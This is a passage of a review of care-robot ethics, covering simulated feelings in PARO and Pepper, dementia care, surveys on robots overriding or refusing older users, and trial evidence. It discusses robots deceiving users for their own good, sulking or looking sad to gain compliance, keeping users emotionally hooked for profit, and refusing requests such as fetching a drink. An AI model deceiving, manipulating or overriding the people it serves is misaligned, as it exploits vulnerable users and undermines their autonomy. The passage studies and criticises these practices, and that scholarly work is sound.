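Danaher thinks that simulated feelings, which worry most critics of social robots, are usually not deceptive. He defends ethical behaviourism, the theory that we should judge our relationships with robots by how the robots behave, because behaviour is the best evidence of what anyone feels, including our friends. He most strongly criticises hidden abilities, which he regards as a form of betrayal, and wants special protections against them.

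Sherry Turkle, a critic of companion machines, rejects this approach, arguing that "simulated love is never love". PARO shows little love even by Danaher's standard, because it coos for anyone who strokes it. A robot that used a language model to remember a user's grandchildren, ask about them and notice when she is low would meet the standard better. Such improvements give Danaher more reason to take robots' affection seriously, but they do not affect Turkle's objection.

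### Deceiving people for their own good

Some writers accept that robots deceive but think they may do so for a good purpose, as people do with white lies and placebos. The title of Matthias's 2015 article, *Robot lies in health care: When is deception morally permissible?*, implies that a deceptive display is not always wrong. Danaher describes a proposal by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that robots should be able to mislead people when this serves a greater good, including getting along with others. In *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations Regarding the Use of Robotic*, Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024) report the view that a robot may deceive someone to improve their health or their life, as when a companion robot calms a distressed person with dementia.

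Rossi, Rossi and Esposito explain in *Robot Sociali per l'Assistenza* why designers are reluctant to give up simulated feelings. Assistive robots often have to encourage people to follow advice, and displays of empathy help change behaviour, though they may count as deceptive. The resident may take her heart drug only because the robot looks sad when she refuses.

Carers of people with dementia face choices about deception every day. Wang and colleagues recount how Dresser, Dworkin's critic, ranks the options. Distracting the person or going along with a false belief is at the milder end, and an outright lie is justified only as a last resort to protect them from harm. In one case, a man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. He could watch her reaction and change his approach the next day. Wang and colleagues doubt that robots can read such subtle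 cues well enough to judge when deception is appropriate, and note that nobody has settled who is responsible if it goes wrong.

Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, look for a position between banning deception and accepting it. People become attached to objects so readily that trying to eliminate deception may be pointless. They therefore propose basing the amount of deception allowed on how vulnerable the user is.

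This is sensible, but the users who are easiest to deceive may not be the ones who would be harmed most. A woman with advanced dementia is more likely than most people to believe that a robot loves her, yet the belief may do her little harm and comfort her a great deal. Even UnHerd accepts that a robot dog or a doll can help someone in her condition. A lonely but competent widower is harder to fool, but if he were fooled, he could spend his savings or neglect his friends. Designers would need to consider what a user could lose through a false belief, as well as how easily the user might form it.

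### A resident who believes the seal is alive

Irena, an invented care home resident with dementia, believes PARO is a live seal. She strokes it every afternoon and is calmer afterwards. She also saves part of her lunch for it.

Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults*, distinguish three false beliefs that such a person may have:

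- She does not realise that human beings are operating the companion.
- She thinks it has the feelings it expresses.
- She thinks it is a real animal.

Portacolone and colleagues studied an American product that displays a cartoon dog or cat on a tablet for about $400 a month. Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watch the user through the camera and type the pet's words, including "I love you". A widower who had worked with computers became very close to his dog, Pony, and reportedly nobody told him about the technicians. Asked about informing users, the developer said the disclosure was "slightly vague", partly on purpose, and that caregivers could decide how to explain it. Portacolone and colleagues limit their analysis to this product, but Palmier and colleagues apply the three categories to robots and to users without dementia.

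No technician operates PARO, so Irena is wrong only in thinking that it is an animal and that it has feelings. These mistakes can have different effects. She saves her lunch for it because she thinks it is an animal that eats. If she turned visitors away to avoid hurting it, she would be doing so because she believes it has feelings, and she might still believe that after learning it is a machine.

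Sparrow would say that staff wronged her if they gave her PARO expecting her to treat it as a real pet. The Sharkeys would ask whether she is eating enough and whether her family still visits. For Sorell and Draper, nobody has deceived her unless someone meant her to think the seal was alive. Danaher could defend PARO's affectionate behaviour on the grounds that behaviour may be the best evidence of affection, but that argument does not support her belief that PARO is an animal that needs feeding.

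Care workers already have to decide what to say when residents take robot cats and dogs for real ones. The workers Iversen, Persson and Thunman interviewed told the truth, stayed vague or lied. Professionals also disagree about how much the deception matters. Those in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* cared more about residents' wellbeing than about the deception, and saw a realistic appearance as an advantage. In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, a few professionals, including a doctor who felt that using robots meant somehow deceiving people, thought that deceiving residents conflicted with professional ethics or dignity.

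Staff need not correct Irena every afternoon, because doing so could distress her for no lasting benefit. But they should introduce PARO as a robot and tell her the truth if she sincerely wants to know. They should also avoid using her belief to control her. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, carers coaxed people out of bed by saying that the robot cat was waiting for them. The lie is kind, but a resident who believes it may worry about the cat on days when she is too ill to get up. If Irena became anxious because the seal never ate, the comfort it gave her would no longer justify leaving her belief uncorrected.

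### When a user's approval is not enough

A robot can manipulate people who have no false beliefs about it. Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots, and deceit* distinguishes manipulation from deception and describes it as changing something by artful or unfair means to serve a purpose. A man may know that his robot dog is a machine and still give in when it sulks. Sparrow noted in 2002 that manufacturers were already programming robot pets to sulk and demand attention.

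A company can profit from the bond that simulated feelings create. The Sharkeys cite a warning by the robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz that a trusted robot could encourage its owner to buy the company's products. Portacolone and colleagues point out that companion services make money only while people keep using them, so companies have an incentive to keep users "emotionally hooked". Families may pay for longer than they can afford, and losing the companion may devastate the user.

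Aylett (2023), in *Embodied conversational agents*, observes that artificial companions try to build an emotional relationship whether or not their services need one. Designers could check whether a service needs such a relationship before giving a robot simulated feelings. A robot can remind a resident to take her tablet, explain what it is for and ask why she does not want it, without claiming that her refusal hurts its feelings.

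Simulated feelings provide the best reason to exclude some behaviour from value adaptation. If a resident takes her medicine whenever the robot looks sad, a robot that learns from her responses will look sad more often and may record that she likes a sensitive companion. Her approval cannot justify the sad display, because the display helped to produce it. She may also approve only because she thinks the sadness is real, and may not realise that her daughter visits less often because the robot seems to keep her mother happy.

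This reasoning supports narrow limits better than a ban on all simulated feelings. Whatever the user prefers, a robot should not pretend to suffer to get her to buy something, obey it or keep using it. It should not hide that it is recording her, or insist that it has feelings when she sincerely asks. Portacolone and colleagues go further for people with cognitive impairment, suggesting that their companion robots should look like robots rather than pets and should not simulate affection. That would prevent Irena's mistake, but it would also remove much of what she enjoys about PARO. It would be paternalistic to forbid a robot from calling a competent widow beautiful every morning if she knows how it works and enjoys the performance.

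### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by finding out how often people with dementia mistake a robot for an animal, and whether relatives visit less once the robot arrives. They could also test Scheutz's suggestion that the law should require robots to keep reminding users that they are machines without emotions. The Sharkeys doubt that these reminders would prevent attachment and fear that they would spoil the comfort users get from the robots. There may also be evidence of a company's intentions, since its sales targets or design documents may show whether it wanted customers to believe that its robot loved them.

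Whether deception requires intention is partly a question about what the word means. Sorell and Draper could accept everything the Sharkeys say about Irena's beliefs and still deny that deception caused them. The important question is what a manufacturer owes to people whose mistakes it foresaw but did not intend, and the answer depends on values. Danaher and Turkle, by contrast, disagree about what it takes to have a feeling. They could watch the same robot for a year, agree on everything it did and still disagree about whether its affection was real.

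If trials showed that PARO made residents like Irena calmer, never upset them and did not reduce the number of visits they received, the Sharkeys would have little reason to object. Sparrow would still say that staff wronged Irena if they hoped she would love PARO as a real pet. He thinks a good life has to be in touch with reality as well as pleasant, so better measurements of her mood would not change his mind.

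## When a robot may act against a user's wishes: what surveys and experiments show

The four views differ on what a robot should do when a user refuses something that would do her good. Researchers have asked older people, carers and the general public what a robot may do in such cases, mostly by having them respond to stories about imaginary robots.

### Four people who ignore their robot

ACCOMPANY was the European project for which Sorell and Draper developed their framework. Draper and Sorell (2017), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report what 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom thought about conflicts between a robot's users and those around them. They took part in 21 focus groups: nine of older people (55 participants), six of relatives and friends who provide care (30) and six of paid carers (38). Each group discussed four invented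 users of Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm:

- Marie, 78, should walk more to heal her leg ulcers. She ignores the robot's suggestions and tells her nurse that she is moving about, although the robot's records show otherwise.
- Frank, 89, has one friend with whom he talks about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online forum, but he says he is too old for new friends.
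- Nina, 70, is rude to her carers and her daughter, so the robot reacts badly when she is rude to it.
- Louis often falls and does not want the robot to alert his family. He also gambles online through it.

Participants usually put autonomy first, as Sorell and Draper do, but made an exception for serious danger. In all the groups, most people thought the robot should call for help if Louis could not get up, even if he didn't want it to. They would let him choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited. One Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. But in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues found no consensus among the older participants on how much danger justifies intervention, so designers have to choose a threshold without one.

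The groups also differed on what should happen when persuasion fails. Older people tended to think that the user's wishes should then prevail. Relatives relied heavily on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in, while paid carers were less willing to give in. One British carer would have told Louis that he could stay at home with their support only if he accepted the alerts. Louis might well agree, but largely because he had no acceptable alternative.

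Most participants did not object to people coaxing Marie or Frank, but they doubted that a robot could do it well. A carer can explain, listen and change the plan, whereas a robot that never tires might wear someone down. They also worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her walk by refusing to fetch her drinks. Some were less strict about the tactics people could use. For example, a French participant suggested showing Frank the forum by pretending to have pressed the wrong button.

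Several participants reasoned that anyone who accepts a robot for health reasons has agreed to cooperate with it. Building on this idea, Draper and Sorell propose that the provider and the user agree, before the robot arrives, on what it is for and who may see its data, perhaps after a trial period. If the user kept ignoring the robot, someone would discuss with her whether to take it away. The robot would not compel her, though losing it could be a severe penalty for someone who cannot manage alone. Draper and Sorell would also have the robot raise an alarm when missed medicine becomes dangerous. But they would not let a nurse check Marie's story against the robot's records without Marie's consent, because patients without robots are free to mislead their nurses.

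These discussions support following the user's own values in everyday matters, a fixed rule for bad falls and negotiation in many of the cases in between. They are weaker evidence for Sorell and Draper's list of values, because the two researchers wrote the stories around that list and then searched the transcripts for the same values, although the participants had not seen the list. The groups also talked about users who could think clearly, so their answers provide little evidence about users with dementia.

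### Repeating, reporting and restraining

Unlike Draper and Sorell, Vanderelst and Willems counted opinions. They ran an online survey to find out whether people agree closely enough for designers to derive a robot's rules from their answers. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues cite the survey in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*. Of the 304 people who completed it, Vanderelst and Willems kept 223, all apparently in the United States, with a median age of 34.

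Respondents read about Annie, who refuses a medicine that would prevent one of eight conditions, ranging from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, they marked which of twelve robot actions they would permit. Six actions affected Annie's privacy, from doing nothing to texting people on a list she could not change. The other six affected her autonomy: accepting her decision, repeating the request, refusing her other orders, switching off her entertainment, blocking her way, and holding her down to give her the medicine.

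Respondents also ranked the actions by how badly they violated privacy or autonomy. Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy. With *m* respondents, the average correlation between two people's rankings is

(*mW* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1)

For 223 people, this is almost the same as *W*, so two respondents picked at random would have ranked the privacy violations in only loosely similar orders.

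They agreed more about some of the actions themselves. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain the patient.
- If the patient risks acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action rather than none.
- If the illness is severe, it should record the refusal and inform a doctor or a person the patient trusts.
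- If the illness is less severe, it should not restrict the patient's freedom.

Severity affected acceptance of privacy actions more than acceptance of autonomy actions, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the regression, an average privacy action was acceptable to about 45% of respondents for the mildest condition and 67% for the most severe. For autonomy, the figures were 32% and 43%. Severity may not be the only explanation, because the three most severe conditions included schizophrenia and depression, and respondents may have doubted that Annie could decide for herself. A better survey would vary her decision-making capacity separately from the harm she risks.

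The survey gives some support to rules fixed in advance, because people agreed about the extremes. But they disagreed about whether the robot should make minor disclosures about less severe illnesses, a category that includes the resident's ordinary evening tablet. If the public is divided on such cases, a designer has more reason to ask the resident instead of imposing one answer.

### Force and firm words

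Laakasuo and colleagues first studied forced medication by having an anthropologist read a story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. In the story, a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient. The residents reacted mainly with aversion and fear. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. A few residents who needed the most care were slightly less upset and "supposed they would get used to anything". Designers who took this resignation for consent would allow robots to override the people least able to resist.

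When asked to imagine a human nurse instead of the robot, some residents found the story worse because a person would know what she was doing, but many found it better because a nurse could ask the doctor for reasons and explain them to the patient. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

In the experiments that followed, participants read a similar story set in 2035. A doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine. The nurse has reason to think the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or respects the patient's refusal. Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7. The table shows how much lower they rated forced medication by a robot than by a human.

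| Participants | What else varied | Robot's rating below the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | The nurse was competent or incompetent | 0.58 or 0.68 |
| 267 visitors to a library in Helsinki | The patient lived or died the next day | 0.56 or 0.70 |

Another online experiment, with 500 people, produced the same pattern whether a human or an AI doctor gave the order. When the nurse respected the refusal, participants generally rated the robot nurse no worse than the human nurse. They preferred an incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor and use force, but did not have this preference for an incompetent robot nurse.

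The results are consistent, but they concern cases where the patient may not have needed to be forced, so they do not show that people would want a robot to let someone die. PARO, Pepper and ElliQ also could not force anyone to take a pill, so for these robots it matters more whether people accept a robot speaking firmly.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers tested this with an adapted version of the story and 524 adults, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese. A nurse or robot called Lena visits the home of a patient who is refusing medicine. The patient is physically ill but has no cognitive problems. Lena explains either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it. She then either accepts the refusal or says the patient will have to take it, but does not use force. The ratings below, again from 1 to 7, combine the human and robot versions.

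| | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants preferred Lena to accept the refusal, but they still rated insisting above the scale's midpoint of 4. They found the robot's conduct as acceptable as the human's, which suggests that people may object more to a machine using force than to a machine disagreeing with them. But the two research teams used different stories and samples, so this comparison is not a direct test. The advantage in trustworthiness appeared only when Lena stressed the benefits of the medicine. Participants assigned the robot less moral responsibility than the human (3.30 against 4.44), so it remains unclear who should be held responsible when the robot insists.

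These ratings favour respecting a competent patient's refusal, whether experts write that into a rule or the robot learns it from its user. They don't settle which robot a designer should build, because that depends on the goal. A care home that wanted residents to like the robot would have it accept refusals, while one that cared most about the robot seeming competent would have it insist. The ratings also leave out the views of the patient in the story and of anyone who had lived with Lena for a month.

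### Whether it matters who owns the robot

A robot can also act against a user's wishes by refusing a request. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on robot ethics, with 325 responses. One scenario involves Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. In another, Jack, a 42-year-old who is severely obese and partly paralysed after a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

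In a poll reported by Robohub, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey the patient at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did. Almost half of those who thought it should always obey a patient who owned it thought it should never obey one who did not. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. Robohub does not describe the respondents, so the exact proportions may not hold for older people or patients.

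Ownership is a poor basis for deciding when a robot may act against its user's wishes. Public programmes now pay for some people's ElliQ robots, and care homes buy robots for their residents. If the owner's wishes prevailed, a wealthy woman who bought her own robot could have wine, while a poorer neighbour with the same illness, whose robot was bought for her, could not. Draper and Sorell's participants suggested a better reason for treating the two women differently, which is that they may have accepted their robots on different terms.

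Some respondents to the poll wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together. Another proposed that it refuse once or twice and then obey. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), which includes the example of a robot that will not bring an alcoholic a beer, similarly proposes that the person who gave the command should be able to override the robot's objection. This approach seems right for Emma if she has the capacity to decide, because the delay gives her a chance to reconsider and leaves the choice with her. It would not satisfy the ACCOMPANY groups in Louis's case, because most participants did not want him to be able to cancel the alarm while he lay on the floor.

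### Care recipients and physical robots

Apart from the older people in the focus groups and the Finnish residents, few of these participants were likely to encounter such a robot soon. Only 11.5% of those in the 2023 experiment had ever needed care. The Swiss nursing home residents interviewed by Zhong and Schmiedel would be more directly affected, and they were the only group that did not ask for the robot to encourage someone who refuses therapy.

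Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied nine patients in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care who ate yoghurt with a feeding robot once a day for five days. The patients were aged 52 to 86, and all had severe difficulty moving their upper bodies. Three controlled the robot with a button and three by looking at it, while for the other three it also spoke. Patients described a stronger sense of autonomy, even though the robot could do little by itself and a roboticist, a nurse and a health assistant were present. The researchers attribute this to how the robot fitted into the patients' care as well as to its technical abilities. Their account supports relational autonomy, but the robot never overrode a patient's wishes, and the hospital excluded patients with dementia.

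A system may reduce people's sense of control without refusing an order. *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (Huang, 2026) studied sensors, alerts and automated recommendations rather than robots. In an experiment with 233 participants, descriptions of more intensive automated care made people feel less autonomous, more watched, and more as if the system was making decisions for them. A survey of 298 people in community care found the same associations. Participants with better digital skills were less likely to feel that the system was taking over their decisions, but their skills did not significantly reduce the feeling of being watched. Teaching a resident how her robot works may therefore help her keep control without making its monitoring less unpleasant.

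Some apparent refusals do not involve a conflict of values. A woman may decline a pill because she remembers taking it an hour ago. She wants to take the right dose, and the robot is meant to help her do that. It should therefore help her check the packet before anyone weighs her autonomy against her health. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) examines what people think of a home healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory, and how the robot's transparency and sociability affect their responses.

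### What people accept and what is right

Vanderelst and Willems argue that surveys give a robot's rules legitimacy, because communities develop their own norms in a similar way, by working out what their members accept. This is a good argument for consulting people before a care home buys a robot. Surveys can show which proposals almost everyone rejects, such as restraint, and where a single rule would offend many users.

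Surveys and experiments cannot show that the majority is right. If 80% of respondents would let a robot text Annie's doctor, the other 20% may include most of the people in Annie's position. Misselhorn's objection to crowd-sourced ethics also applies, because a majority of strangers has no clearer authority over a competent patient than a panel of ethicists does.

People's answers about a story may also not predict how they would react if it happened to them. Someone who approves of a robot reporting missed medicine may feel betrayed when it reports her. Louis might object to alarms, then change his mind after a fall leaves him on the floor overnight. Vanderelst and Willems note that people tend to be more sceptical about hypothetical care robots than about robots they have met, so surveys may sometimes exaggerate resistance.

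### An experiment that would separate the views

A more informative experiment would use a real robot, residents who have the capacity to consent, and a low-stakes request, such as drinking a glass of water. For every resident, the robot would tell a nurse after two refusals. Beforehand, researchers would record how each resident ranks health, privacy and independence. They would then ask each resident how they felt about the rule before it first applied to them, on the day it did, and a month later.

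If residents who rank privacy highest resented the report far more than the others did, a uniform rule would be harder on them, and Misselhorn's case for individual profiles would be stronger. If rankings made little difference, experts could set one rule for everyone with less worry. Researchers could also randomly choose half the residents to discuss the rule with a nurse and a relative before it took effect. Less resentment in that half would suggest that negotiation has value even when it does not change what the robot does. An advocate from outside the home would need to interview these residents privately, in case they had merely learned not to complain.

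Researchers could test the case for limiting simulated feelings by having the robot announce its report plainly to some residents and with a sad face to others. They would check whether the sad face made people drink more, and whether residents still approved once someone explained why the robot had looked sad.

The robot could also give residents a few minutes to cancel the report. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) similarly distinguishes between systems that ask for confirmation, systems that act but let the user undo the action, and systems that act fully automatically. If most residents were content as long as they could cancel, designers would have less need to override them in everyday matters. The experiment could not safely include missed heart drugs, because a resident who cancelled the report might die.

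## Deception and attachment in older adults: evidence from field studies and trials

Critics of robots that simulate feelings predict that some older people will believe a robot's emotional displays, become attached to it and be worse off as a result. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly in separate studies. Those who asked about deception worked mainly with healthy people, while those who ran trials in dementia care focused on mood and behaviour rather than residents' beliefs about the robot.

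### Pepper in two retirement villages

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) describes an early field test. The researchers recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages to meet a Pepper robot eight times over four weeks. Pepper talked about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds, asked simple questions and gave scripted replies in sessions of five to eight minutes. A hidden experimenter prompted it to continue at the right moments because speech recognition was not good enough.

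Pepper had an emotive style and a neutral one. In the emotive style, it spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger arm movements when the topic was happy, and did the reverse when the topic was sad. Ten of the participants who finished had four sessions with one style and then four with the other, in varying order. Four more, the control group, had sessions only with the neutral robot.

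The analysis covers these 14 people, who were 61 to 90 years old. One other participant could not finish, and the researchers excluded two who scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of cognitive function. Participants filled in questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions and again at a debriefing without the robot. Van Maris and colleagues measured deception indirectly, by checking whether people rated the emotive Pepper as more intelligent or more of a social being than the neutral one. Higher ratings might mean that its behaviour had misled them.

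The emotive behaviour had no apparent effect. The ten people who met both styles rated them similarly on every measure of acceptance and perception, and were no more attached to Pepper after one than after the other. Compared with the control group, they saw Pepper as more of a social being and agreed more strongly with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". After the last session, they were also more anxious than the control group about using Pepper, but not at the debriefing.

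These differences are weak evidence of deception. The questionnaires measured nine aspects of acceptance and four of perception, and included nine statements about attachment. At a 5% threshold, about one of these 22 comparisons would look significant by chance. The control group was also so small that one or two unsentimental people could have lowered its average.

Attachment was low in five of the 14 participants, medium in seven and high in two. The two highly attached people averaged about 4.1 out of 5, and their attachment was already high after four sessions and stayed high. Both had met the emotive robot, but this could be chance, because ten of the 14 participants had met it and two people picked at random would both come from that group about half the time. Average attachment did not grow over the four weeks, although the researchers had expected it to. Participants also reported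 feeling less emotionally affected by Pepper over time.

In the final interviews, four people said they would miss Pepper. Two of them had scored low on attachment, and van Maris and colleagues suggest that they may have been thinking of the whole experience more than the robot. The interviewer also explained emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said yes, including both highly attached participants, but all three found it acceptable because a robot without emotions would have seemed too much like a machine.

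The two most attached people could describe the robot as deceptive and still like it. This fits Coeckelbergh's comparison with a magic show better than the idea that users are passive victims, although nobody knows what the two would have said before the interviewer explained the term. Attachment may still carry risks for people who understand the robot. The two highly attached participants trusted Pepper more than those with low attachment did (3.75 against 2.75 out of 5), and the risk Scheutz warns about, that robots could sell things to their owners, depends on trust.

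The results also weaken one argument for simulated feelings, because the emotive style did not make Pepper more enjoyable, likeable or trusted. Designers might lose little by leaving it out of a robot lecturer.

### Why healthy volunteers cannot settle the matter for dementia

The study excluded two people for low cognitive scores, and they were probably the most likely to misunderstand what Pepper was. In the village where everyone took the cognitive test, the remaining participants scored between 26 and 30. Thirteen participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely, so they had less reason than most care home residents to want a robot's company. Each participant spent at most about an hour with Pepper, in lessons about ancient monuments.

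A sample of 14 can also miss serious harm. If a robot badly affected one user in ten, there would be about a 23% chance (0.9<sup>14</sup>) that none of the 14 were badly affected.

Van Maris and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier study by Klamer and Allouch, who used similar questionnaires with people who had mild cognitive impairment. Those participants rated their robot higher on nearly every measure. The robot and the activities were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence that people with dementia would react more strongly.

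### What people say about being deceived

Researchers can also ask people in advance how they would feel about being deceived. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a June 2020 survey of 825 American adults with an average age of 64. Respondents saw pictures of two talking companions, one of them ElliQ. They then imagined having dementia and said how they would feel if their main carer let them believe that such a companion was a real human.

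| | Aged 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with being allowed to believe it is human | 73% | 64% |
| Think a talking companion would make them feel less lonely | 24% | 42% |

The older group was therefore more sceptical on both questions, although companies design these products mainly for older people. Women were less comfortable with the deception than men, and people confident with computers were more comfortable with it. About a quarter of respondents reported memory problems, but their views on deception did not clearly differ from the others'.

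In the comments, people most often raised privacy, followed by the worry that robots would replace human contact. Sixteen people expected not to care how others used such robots with them if they had dementia. The dispute between Dworkin and Dresser also applies to whether carers should respect a woman's earlier discomfort, even if the belief would now comfort her. Care homes could ask new residents the question and record the answers in the residents' value profiles.

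The survey is a limited guide to policy because nearly all respondents were white, all belonged to an online research panel, and none had dementia. The question was also about mistaking a machine for a person, which many people may find more disturbing than mistaking a robotic seal for a real one.

### PARO compared with a switched-off PARO

Evidence about people with dementia comes mainly from trials of PARO, a robotic seal. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of these trials, with 415 residents of 28 Australian care facilities. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the trial, and PARO's inventor lent five of the robots.

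The researchers randomly assigned whole facilities to one of three groups. In the first, each resident received PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In the second, residents received the same seal with its robotic features disabled, which made it a soft toy. The third continued with usual care. An assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, left the resident alone with it and came back to collect it. Leaving residents alone let the researchers measure the robot's effect without a helper's encouragement.

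The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The researchers treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | PARO against the switched-off seal | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable |
| Positive talk involving the seal | 0.29 | Not applicable |
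| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 |
| Less agitation, from video | No clear difference | 0.12 |
| Less agitation, rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

PARO held people's attention better than the toy, but it did not clearly improve their mood or calm them more. The staff ratings are less reliable than the video because many carers left the forms incomplete.

Some of PARO's effect was novelty. Its advantage over usual care in pleasure fell from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10. PARO also gave more pleasure than the toy in week 1, but by week 5 the difference was no longer clear. Five weeks after the sessions ended, almost no benefit remained.

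The videos also showed more anger in the PARO group than in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. A few residents accounted for the difference. Some became angry because PARO interrupted what they were doing or because other residents kept handling it, and others because the assistant took it away. Anger at having PARO taken away is a sign of attachment that the trial's main measures did not capture.

These results matter for the argument that a robot may deceive people for their own good. Before a care home lets a resident believe that PARO is a living seal because it calms her, it should try a soft toy, which seems to calm people about as well and doesn't make sounds of pleasure when she strokes it. She may also mistake the toy for an animal, but it isn't programmed to act as if it loved her. The better reason to use PARO is that it gets people looking and talking, which is valuable for residents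 who otherwise spend much of the day sitting or asleep. *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal* (Crist, 2017) reports a small study in which relatives also said that PARO prompted more social interaction than a look-alike toy.

### The trials taken together

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots, with 2,476 participants, and combined the results of 20. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples:

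*g* ≈ *d* × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9))

where *N* is the number of people in the two groups. Positive values favour the robot. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average effect, and the prediction interval shows the range in which the effect in a new care setting would probably fall.

| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
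| Behavioural and psychological symptoms | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation (PARO only) | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |

The depression estimate includes some children, so it is a poor guide to dementia care. Only the first result is statistically significant. It comes from six trials, and removing any one of five of them makes it non-significant. In one of those five, the results table contradicts the summary about whether symptoms rose or fell. The largest effect among the six, 1.05, came from a four-month trial of Joy for All cats and dogs, which are much simpler machines than PARO. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of this evidence as low for symptoms and very low for everything else, and conclude that it does not yet support routine use.

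Kim and Jeon estimate an effect of 0.32 on agitation. A 2019 review, *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, found the same effect when it combined two trials, and reported it as statistically significant. Kim and Jeon's interval is wider even though they included four trials, partly because they used a more cautious method for small numbers of studies. A modest calming effect is still the best guess, but a care home that buys PARO could see no effect.

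Some people can also do worse even when the average result is good. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* notes that one dementia trial found some negative effects in the robot group, including on irritability. Staff who introduce a robot should therefore watch how each resident reacts and take the robot away from anyone it upsets.

It is unclear which residents benefit most. According to *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a further analysis of ten weeks of PARO sessions found that people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more. But in nurse-led group sessions, it was people with severe dementia whose quality of life held steady and who used less psychotropic medication. This may be because people with severe dementia need someone to help them engage with the robot.

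### Whether the staff or the robot does the work

Kim and Jeon found the most consistent signs of benefit when trained staff led PARO sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week, for at least ten weeks. They recommend robots only as an addition to human care. Acceptance also tended to be higher when someone was there to help.

This evidence is hard to interpret, because half an hour of a nurse's company may help a resident with or without a robot. For this reason, Moyle and colleagues left residents alone with PARO, the robotic seal, and found small effects. A trial in which the same nurse used PARO with some residents and a soft toy with others would show what the robot adds to the nurse's attention.

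In a trial in Japanese group homes, Inoue and colleagues tested whether residents could benefit from PARO with little help from staff. Staff put the robot on the day-room table for an hour, invited people to play with it and otherwise did not intervene. Some homes did this once a week and others three times. After a month, carers' scores for the burden of residents' symptoms had fallen by 3.29 points more in the homes with three weekly sessions. The 1.98-point difference in symptom severity was not statistically significant.

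The trial cannot show that PARO was the cause. It had no group without PARO, and it ended early because of the pandemic, with 85 of the planned 147 participants. Residents in the homes with three sessions also had milder symptoms at the start. The carers who scored the burden knew how often residents had sessions, and an hour in which residents entertain themselves is a relief for staff with or without a robot. PARO's inventor co-authored the paper but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

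Results from staffed sessions may not carry over to private homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that care homes usually have somebody on site who can reset or reposition a robot, whereas people at home may go a long time between visits. Only two of the 34 trials that Kim and Jeon reviewed took place in homes or the community, and the effects in those two trials were smaller and less consistent.

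### ElliQ and Hyodol

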